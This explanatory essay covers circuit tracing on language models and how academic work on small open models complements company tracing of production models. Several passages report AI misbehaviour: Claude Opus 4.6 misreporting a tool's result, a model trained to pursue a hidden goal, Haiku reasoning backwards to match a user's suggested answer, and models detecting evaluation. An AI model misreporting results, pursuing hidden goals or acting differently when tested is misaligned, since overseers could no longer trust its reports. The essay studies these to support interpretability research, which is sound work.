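# What academic circuit tracing on small open models can contribute when only AI companies can trace production models

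## Circuit tracing and who can do it on which models

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model produced a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. A researcher picks a prompt and the word the model gave next, and the method produces a diagram of the intermediate steps between the two. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version now in common use. The team worked at Anthropic and applied the method to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

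Most researchers could repeat only the first half of that. Tracing requires a model's weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts), and companies usually keep the weights of their production models, the ones they deploy to users, secret. Outside researchers, who work at universities, non-profits and small companies and have no internal access to a frontier developer's models, therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For circuit tracing, these have mostly been models of 27 billion parameters or fewer. Which work at that size is worth doing, if any, depends on what the method involves and on what each party gives up by doing it.

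### From a model to a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from "Dallas" to the last word of the prompt. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that later layers read from.

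A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a model's computation from individual neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Circuit tracing therefore starts by finding units that are easier to interpret than neurons.

Those units come from a transcoder, a sparse network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. The transcoder takes the MLP's input vector x and computes a list of activations, a = f(W_enc·x + b_enc), where the function f sets most entries to zero. It then rebuilds the MLP's output as W_dec·a + b_dec. Each entry in a is a feature, which (if training went well) responds to one recognisable pattern or concept, such as mentions of Texas. The list is much longer than the input vector, often 32 times or more. Training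 reduces both the gap between the real and rebuilt outputs and the amount of feature activity. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, around a hundred features were active at each position. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly.

A per-layer transcoder reads from and writes to the same layer. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This makes the graphs shorter and simpler, but the transcoder takes more compute to train.

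Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives the replacement model. It is an imperfect copy. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and with it the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy cases are missing from that figure.)

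For each prompt they traced, they ran the original model, measured what the transcoder missed at each layer and position, and added it back to the copy as a constant. Each correction appears in the final diagram as an error node, which feeds into later features but has no inputs, and nobody can say what it represents. They also froze, at their values from the original run, the attention patterns, which set how much each position reads from each other position, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors.

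After these repairs, the copy's output on that prompt exactly equals the original's. The repairs guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. The freezing makes every step between the output of one feature and the input of the next linear, involving only addition and multiplication by constants, so a researcher can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly. Earlier methods had to switch features off one at a time, which is slow, or approximate the effects.

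The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the make-up of the virtual weight for per-layer transcoders. It is the product of the source's decoder vector (what the feature writes), the Jacobian of the frozen model (the matrix that carries a small change at one point in the network to a later point) and the target's encoder vector (what the target reads). With invented numbers, a source with activation 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its whole input, before the function f decides whether it fires.

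The result is an attribution graph for that one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges arriving at each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They also use the same matrix to calculate the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the input through features rather than error nodes.

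A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes. A person labels the features and groups similar ones into "supernodes", which is slow and depends on judgement.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it there. Researchers suppress or amplify a feature and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. They also disturbed the repaired copy and the original in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew significantly with each further layer. I think these results support the broad outline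 of a graph much more strongly than its fine detail.

Freezing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges running from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that attention picks out "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". Tools that also trace attention have begun to appear, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and circuits, now offers one from the OpenMOSS group. Error nodes can also leave gaps in the explanation. On a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes over the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal.

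### Gemma-2-2B and the capital of Texas

Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model computes the state first and then its capital, or uses a direct association learned in training between Dallas and Austin, two Texan cities that often appear in the same texts.

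Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describe two kinds of path in the attribution graph. In one, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which in turn activate features that promote the word "Austin". The other kind is a shortcut that goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Anyone can open a graph for a close variant of the prompt in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* without installing anything.

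Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, tested the Texas step. They traced a matching prompt about Oakland and found features for California in the corresponding place. In the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento", the capital of California, became the top answer at 30.3%. The runner-up before the swap, "not", stayed at 7.7%, so the intervention did not simply scramble the output.

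The swap is good evidence that the Texas features can control which capital the model outputs. It is weaker evidence about how much they contribute at their normal strength, because multiplying by −4 and by 10 are large changes. Some of the 8.7% left for "Austin" may come from the shortcut paths, though Texas features that the researchers missed would have the same effect. The graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show the steps behind one answer but does not directly show how the model stores state capitals in general.

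### What tracing requires

Five things have to be in place before anyone can produce a graph like this one.

- The model's weights. Without them nobody can replace the MLP layers, compute virtual weights or intervene on a feature.
- Activations over many tokens. Transcoders learn from recordings of what goes into and comes out of each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for their largest run on the 18-layer model and about 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Storing the activations of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 1 billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes, by Lindsey and colleagues' count, so most groups keep a smaller buffer and refill it as they go.
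- Gradients. Computing the edges takes a backward pass through the model for each target node, so the cost grows with the number of active features.
- Trained transcoders for every MLP layer, along with the example texts that let a person label each feature.
- Compute. Tracing itself is cheap once the transcoders exist: Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Training is the expensive part, at roughly 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma-2-2B, by Ameisen and colleagues' estimate.

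A customer who uses a production model through a chat window or an API gets text and perhaps some token probabilities. Of the five things on the list, the customer has only their own compute. A team inside the company can have all five, and it can also trace open-weight models.

In practice, the supply of transcoders limits which models outside researchers can trace. The PyPI software page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists ready-made sets for Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion, and a few smaller models. Gemma-2-2B is small enough to trace on the free graphics cards of Google Colab, an online notebook service. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced Qwen-3 models up to the 14-billion size and called their work the largest feature-circuit study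 on open models to date.

A group that wants to trace a model missing from the list can train its own transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* did this for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model that handles images as well as text, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. But open weights alone are not enough to trace a very large model, because the group still has to pay for the training, and circuit-tracer, as Hanna and colleagues described it in 2025, needs the whole model to fit on a single graphics card.

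Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that access varies within AI companies, and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do. In the same article, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that work without model access feels less relevant to some researchers. Such work may be less relevant in particular cases, but lack of access alone does not make it so, as a distinction from economics shows.

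### Absolute and comparative advantage

A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do more of the task than another party with the same resources. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task, even if the other party is better at it. David Ricardo developed the idea of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade even when one of them is more productive at everything.

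In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company team and a university group each have one year to spend. They can trace production models or run validation studies, in which they check the tracing method on a small model whose mechanism is already known by other means.

| If the whole year goes to one task | Production traces | Small-model validation studies |
|---|---|---|
| Company team | 4 | 8 |
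| University group | 0 | 4 |

The company has the absolute advantage in both production traces and validation studies. But it can complete either 4 traces or 8 studies in a year, so it gives up half a production trace for each study. The university gives up none, because it can't trace production models. It therefore has the comparative advantage in validation, even though each study takes it twice as long.

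Suppose the company, working alone, would split its year evenly and finish 2 traces and 4 studies. If the university does the 4 studies instead, the company can spend the whole year tracing and finish 4 traces. The university's help therefore adds 2 production traces without the university working on a production model.

All of this assumes that the studies are worth something to someone. Let v be the worth of one study, measured in production traces. The university's year then adds 4v, which is nothing if v is zero, however little the university gave up. Even a careful study of a 2-billion-parameter model is worth nothing if nobody uses the result and it has no bearing on any other model. If v is above one half, the company does better to run studies itself than to trace, and the university usefully adds to the number of studies done. The interesting case is when v is between zero and one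 half, because a company that spends its time well then runs no validation studies, and these studies, though still worth having, get done only if outsiders do them.

The example understates what the university gives up by doing validation, because it gives the university only two things to do. A real group could also write software or study something other than circuit tracing, and each validation study means giving up the best of the alternatives. The zero in the table could also change. If a company gave the group access and the group could then finish 1 production trace a year, it would give up a quarter of a trace for each study, still less than the half a trace the company gives up. At 3 traces a year, the group would give up three quarters of a trace per study, and the company would have the comparative advantage in validation.

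Outside researchers have four broad options. They can build shared tools, which increase the number of traces or studies that anyone can finish in a year. They can develop better methods, which leave less of each graph unexplained and which companies can adopt for their own models. They can validate tracing against known answers, which helps everyone, including the companies, judge how far to trust the graphs they already have. They can also seek access to production models, which would let them trace models that only the companies can trace now.

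## What Anthropic has traced in its production models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight production model the company had released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which reproduced its model less accurately than the transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model. Ameisen and colleagues give a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the research model, even though the Haiku transcoder had more features active at each position (235 on average, against 88).

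The study contains ten investigations, nine of Haiku and one of a model that other researchers had specially trained to have a hidden goal. Eight of the ten, in brief:

| Behaviour | What the graphs and follow-up tests suggested |
|---|---|
| Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | Haiku goes through features for Texas, with a direct shortcut running alongside |
| Giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | The same features handle "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and separate features set the output language |
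| Adding 36 and 59 | One path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit; asked how it did it, Haiku describes carrying the one |
| Choosing a question to ask about a patient | Features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt never names, lead to the symptom Haiku asks about |
| Refusing a harmful request | Features for particular harms feed general "harmful request" features |
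| Answering a request that hides the word "bomb" in initials | Haiku spells the word out letter by letter and has no internal representation of the whole word until it has written it |
| Showing its working on a cosine it cannot compute | Haiku works backwards from the answer the user suggested |
| Pursuing a hidden goal (the specially trained model) | A feature for that goal is active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject |

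The other two, on rhyme and on made-up answers, show best how the researchers tested a graph and where the tests fell short.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could produce this rhyme by writing the second line freely and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing a rhyming word first and building the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Haiku used the first method.

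Tracing back from "rabbit", the last word of the second line, Anthropic's researchers found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which fed later features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons.

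The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one position after another. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. When they injected "green" into one of these poems, whose first line ended in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light".

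The test of different positions is probably the best evidence for planning. If the "green" feature simply made the word "green" more likely wherever it was active, adding it later in the line should have worked at least as well. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, and the graphs cannot show which.

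### Made-up answers

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds that it has no record of him. Outside the chat format, it completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues investigated what stops it from guessing in the chat.

In the graph for the response where Haiku apologizes instead of naming a sport, features related to sport favor naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be Haiku's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

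An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but in the Jordan prompt it matters that some features are silent or nearly so. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, and that it has no general way to pick the relevant silent features out of tens of millions.

Most of the interventions worked as the researchers predicted. Amplifying the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with a word such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the graph had implied that it might. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their natural activity to get interesting effects,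 and they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain an error that Haiku makes without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it said it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The familiar name seems to have been enough to switch off the default, even though Haiku had no correct paper to offer. The study does not establish how many other hallucinations arise in the same way.

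### How often tracing gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying. The published investigations are all successes, and even in those they believe they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call the cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, though it may not operate in others.

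Tracing can fail on a simple multiple-choice question. Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed traces the letter "B" back to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't usefully explain how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer. Haiku did that through attention, as in the Aunt Sally example.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when a graph works, a trained person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, with further time needed for interventions. Although this is fast for a research project, it is slow for checking the thousands of transcripts that a safety assessment may cover.

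A method that works a quarter of the time can still be very useful for discovery, because one successful trace can reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, so a search that found no problem would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

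### A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6

Eleven months after the Haiku study, Anthropic used attribution graphs while assessing a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, before release. It describes the case in the *System Card* (2026), the report released with the model in February.

Anthropic's automated audits found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned, typically when the tool's result was wrong or surprising. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial look at the model's internal activity found features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was deliberately misleading the user.

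The attribution graph indicated that Opus 4.6 had already worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active at that point. When the model wrote the result, attention to the tool's output promoted 492, but attention to the earlier calculation promoted 491 more strongly. Anthropic concluded that the model reported the wrong number because of this competition, not because it intended to deceive.

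Other methods complicated that conclusion. After Opus 4.6 wrote 491, features for deception and mistakes became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in ordinary language. On the token after "491", the oracle wrote "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic's overall reading is that the wrong report began with the earlier calculation, and that the model then detected the discrepancy and represented its answer as misleading.

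The deception features alone would have suggested a more alarming explanation, but the graph separated what caused the number from what the model represented afterwards. The graph covers only one episode, and the published account describes no experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the "ends in 91" feature to see whether Opus 4.6 would then report 492. It also describes no resulting change to the model or its training. Anthropic says it has no evidence that the behaviour spreads to other forms of deception, but notes this as a theoretical concern.

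Anthropic had also changed the technique since the Haiku study. The Opus 4.6 graphs used weakly causal crosscoders, which are related to the cross-layer transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues had already written in 2025 that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term choice. Outside researchers who build tools around one type of transcoder therefore risk improving a part that Anthropic has replaced. Work on problems that any version of the method will face, such as how to test a graph, carries less of that risk.

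### Other internal methods in the system cards

Attribution graphs were one of several methods in the Opus 4.6 assessment. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into features much as a transcoder does but does not model how the layer computes its output. It used these features and the activation oracle to study why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian or Arabic, and why the model refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Such methods show what a model represents at a given moment. They reveal less about how one representation led to another, but researchers can run them over many transcripts.

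This larger-scale work is prominent in the later system cards. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on analyses of the model's internals, whose headings include large-scale monitoring of activations during training, the internal representations behind destructive actions, and experiments that inhibit representations of being evaluated. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has headings on automated monitoring of activations and on steering the model to reduce its awareness of being graded.

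Attribution graphs appear in none of those headings. They don't appear in the headings of the Opus 4.6 card either, although Anthropic used them there, so their absence does not show that the company has stopped tracing circuits. The safer conclusion is that monitoring and steering now have a clear place in its assessments, while the place of circuit tracing is uncertain. Outside researchers therefore have less reason to improve attribution graphs on the assumption that Anthropic will use them routinely. The 491 case suggests a narrower role for the graphs, in which monitoring flags a suspicious episode and a graph helps explain it.

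### What Anthropic has that outsiders lack

Anthropic has the weights of its production models and also snapshots of each model from different points in training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that the autoencoder still worked on others, so the team could study the model as it changed. Most people who download an open-weight model get only the finished version.

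Anthropic can also use training transcripts to find situations worth studying. It monitored features related to being tested across a fraction of Opus 4.6's training transcripts. One class of these features was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, and Anthropic used those transcripts to identify particular training environments that made the model suspect a test. An outsider with the final weights but no transcripts would have had to guess which situations to try.

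Training data also affects which features a transcoder learns. Ameisen and colleagues trained Haiku's transcoder on a mixture of ordinary text and the data Anthropic used to turn Haiku into an assistant. In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few features for refusal. A group that has an open model's weights but not its later training data could produce a tidy graph that omits much of the behaviour the group wanted to explain.

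Insiders also see new behaviour first, and sometimes only they see it. The switching into Russian and Arabic occurred in earlier versions of Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an early snapshot for three working days and tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. A few outside organisations, including METR, have had other kinds of access, but most researchers get access to a model only after its developer has found and perhaps removed the behaviour of interest.

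Anthropic's compute also lets it train much larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 3,844 hours on an H100, about 18 times their estimate for the 2-billion-parameter version. Haiku's transcoder had six times as many features as the one in the 9-billion-parameter estimate, and Anthropic trained it on more than five times as many tokens. If training time grows in proportion to both, training a transcoder with that many features and tokens for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma would take roughly 120,000 hours. The time for Haiku itself would depend on the model's size, which is secret.

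Trained transcoders are themselves an advantage, because tracing takes little compute once they exist. Outsiders can reduce this advantage for open models by sharing the transcoders they train, but they still lack production models' weights and training transcripts.

### Why nobody outside can repeat the results

Anthropic published interactive graphs from its Haiku work, along with the texts on which features fire and a detailed description of the method. It also released code for the graph interface and guidance on training transcoders. Readers can use this material to check whether a feature's label fits its examples, or whether the study's simplified diagram fairly summarises the larger graph.

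In the larger graph, Lindsey and colleagues marked some nodes of interest so that pruning would keep them, and merged the error nodes from all layers into one at each position. These choices make the graph easier to read, but they prevent readers from recovering everything the researchers chose from. The published account of the 491 case gives readers less to inspect: a schematic of the graph and examples of a few features.

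Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun either analysis, because doing so requires the model's weights and the trained transcoders (or crosscoders). Outsiders cannot trace a new prompt in Haiku to see whether the planning circuit appears, or search the three-quarters of prompts for which tracing gave no satisfying explanation for evidence against the published mechanisms.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the interventions either, and these involve choices that can affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The procedure holds activity before the chosen layer at fixed values, so direct effects on features up to that point must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues disclose this and rightly put most weight on changes in the model's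 output. An independent group could go further by choosing each intervention's layer and strength in advance and counting how many of the graph's predictions came true.

This problem is more serious in the Opus 4.6 case because Anthropic suspected deception in a model it was preparing to sell, and its own graph led it to a more benign explanation. Nothing suggests that the explanation is wrong, and Anthropic published the evidence that complicated it. But anyone who relies on the explanation has to trust the company's choice of episode, its labels for the features and its reading of the graph.

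Outsiders can check some consequences of a graph without seeing inside the model. In the cosine investigation, Lindsey and colleagues predicted that if Haiku was working backwards from the user's suggested answer, changing the suggestion would change its reasoning to match, and it consistently did. In a problem that Haiku could solve, the suggestion did not change its final answer. Anyone with ordinary access to Haiku could run that test, but it would not confirm the individual features, since several internal mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The test also depends on the company offering access to the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, so most researchers could not test even its behaviour.

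Researchers can also look for the same mechanism in an open model, as others did when they swapped Texas for California in Gemma-2-2B. Finding it makes the account of Haiku more plausible and shows that the method can find such a mechanism in more than one model. But it doesn't verify the Haiku graph, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the smaller model might lack the mechanism or its transcoders might have missed it.

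## Circuit-tracer, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope 2 as shared tools

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku study, but anyone can apply the same method to a small open model with circuit-tracer, a free library that computes attribution graphs. Anthropic released it on 29 May 2025, along with a Neuronpedia page where visitors can make graphs in a browser. Michael Hanna, then at the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports research projects (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had led the original work at Anthropic, mentored them. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version.

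The first release came with worked examples for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its Gemma graphs relied on transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained in 2024 for Gemma Scope, so the first public tracing tool needed contributions from two AI companies.

### What circuit-tracer computes

Hanna and colleagues divide circuit tracing into four jobs: training transcoders, finding a circuit, displaying and labelling it, and intervening on the model to test it. Several open libraries could already train transcoders. When Hanna and Piotrowski began, nobody had published code for Anthropic's tracing algorithm, although the non-profit EleutherAI released its own version at about the same time. Circuit-tracer does the last three jobs and leaves out training, partly because of the cost of training.

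The user chooses a model and a set of transcoders and supplies a prompt. Circuit-tracer runs the model and selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It works backwards from each token and returns the attribution graph as a matrix of direct effects. A user can also trace the difference between two candidate tokens, for instance to see why a model gave "Austin" a higher probability than "Sacramento".

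Memory was the main engineering problem. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. This let Hanna and colleagues trace models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools could trace only those of up to 2 billion. Prompt length is still a constraint because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. On long prompts, the matrix becomes too large to handle unless the user limits how many nodes to trace.

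To intervene, the user specifies a layer, a position, a feature and the value it should take. The library can keep the change in place while the model generates a longer text. Hanna and colleagues used this to look for another of the Haiku findings, that separate features set the output language. Gemma-2-2B normally continued the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their normal value, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". They report only one sampled continuation and don't compare it with an equally strong change to unrelated features, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

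At first the library handled only certain model designs well. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced a version that works with any model in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard code library for open models, as long as someone supplies the transcoders.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia as a site for browsing features. The site now uses circuit-tracer to produce a graph from a visitor's prompt in a few seconds. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, and that the site had reached a record 100,000 API calls (automated requests) a day. The API figure covers the whole site. The graph count includes graphs that people made out of curiosity and closed again, so it is evidence of demand but little evidence of research use.

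The feature labels probably matter more to researchers than the traffic does. A language model writes most of them, and the older method showed it only the text on which a feature fires. That works badly for a feature that promotes a particular next word. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires just before "8", and under the older method even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". Lin's newer method also shows the labelling model the tokens that come next, and the resulting label was "say 8". Someone reading an attribution graph would interpret that node quite differently depending on which label it had. Lin expects the newer method to do worse on subtle patterns that run across longer texts.

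By August 2025, visitors to Neuronpedia could also intervene from the browser. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives the Dallas prompt as an example. Suppressing the Texas features made Gemma-2-2B answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" features made it answer "Texas". Neuronpedia also added graphs for Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, but initially capped prompts at 64 tokens. That is a few sentences, much less than such a model typically writes while it reasons. In the same month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint study in which four teams divided the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder.

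Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other software if they follow its file format. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes work that builds on these tools. Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, wrote a program that searches any graph in this format for small, recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. Researchers at Meta had trained transcoders of a type that circuit-tracer could not load, and Zheng Zhao worked with Hanna to add support for them. Kenney could try his idea without training a transcoder or writing a tracing algorithm, and a shared tool saves each new user the same work.

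### Gemma Scope 2

The largest collection of transcoders is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), each in pretrained and chat-tuned versions. Every layer of every model has per-layer transcoders, in widths of roughly 16,000 and 256,000 features, and sparse autoencoders at three points. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total. To its knowledge, no AI lab had made a larger open release of interpretability tools.

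Many of the transcoders described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) are skip transcoders, which add W_skip·x, a direct linear map from the input x, to the usual W_dec·a + b_dec. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and the extra term reproduces that part without using features. With the same number of active features, skip transcoders reconstructed the output more accurately than transcoders without the term.

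Only the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models have cross-layer transcoders, because these need much more computing as models get deeper. Each feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, so a 20-layer model needs 210 decoders and a 60-layer model needs 1,830, compared with 20 and 60 for per-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computing by skipping inactive features, and they started training from finished single-layer models, leaving out features that nearly duplicated ones already chosen. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers.

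Outsiders have most reason to trace the 27-billion model, which is closer in size to a production model, but they have to use per-layer transcoders. On a test prompt for the 1-billion chat model, McDougall and colleagues found that graphs from cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than per-layer graphs to account for the same share of the influence on the output. For every model size, DeepMind also trained weakly causal crosscoders, the type of component that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, but each covers only four layers, too few to trace a computation through the whole model.

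The training data may be harder for a university to match than the computing power. For the pretrained models, DeepMind used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, which outsiders don't have. For the chat models, it took user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma write the replies, and continued training on those conversations. A university group could copy this chat stage, since the prompts are public and the model is open. The chat versions are probably the better choice for most safety questions, because Anthropic's researchers found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on ordinary text.

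### CLT-Forge and the cost of training

*CLT-Forge*, which appeared in March 2026, comes mainly from researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto. It reduces the resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders.

- It stores the recorded activations at lower numerical precision and compresses them. For 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The lower precision introduces an error of 12.5% in the stored activations.
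- It divides the features among several graphics cards, so that no single card has to hold the whole transcoder.
- It switches to a faster calculation, which reads only the decoder weights of active features, once training has made the activations sparse enough.

With these savings, the team trained a transcoder with about 1 million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The team's transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached replacement scores of about 0.8.

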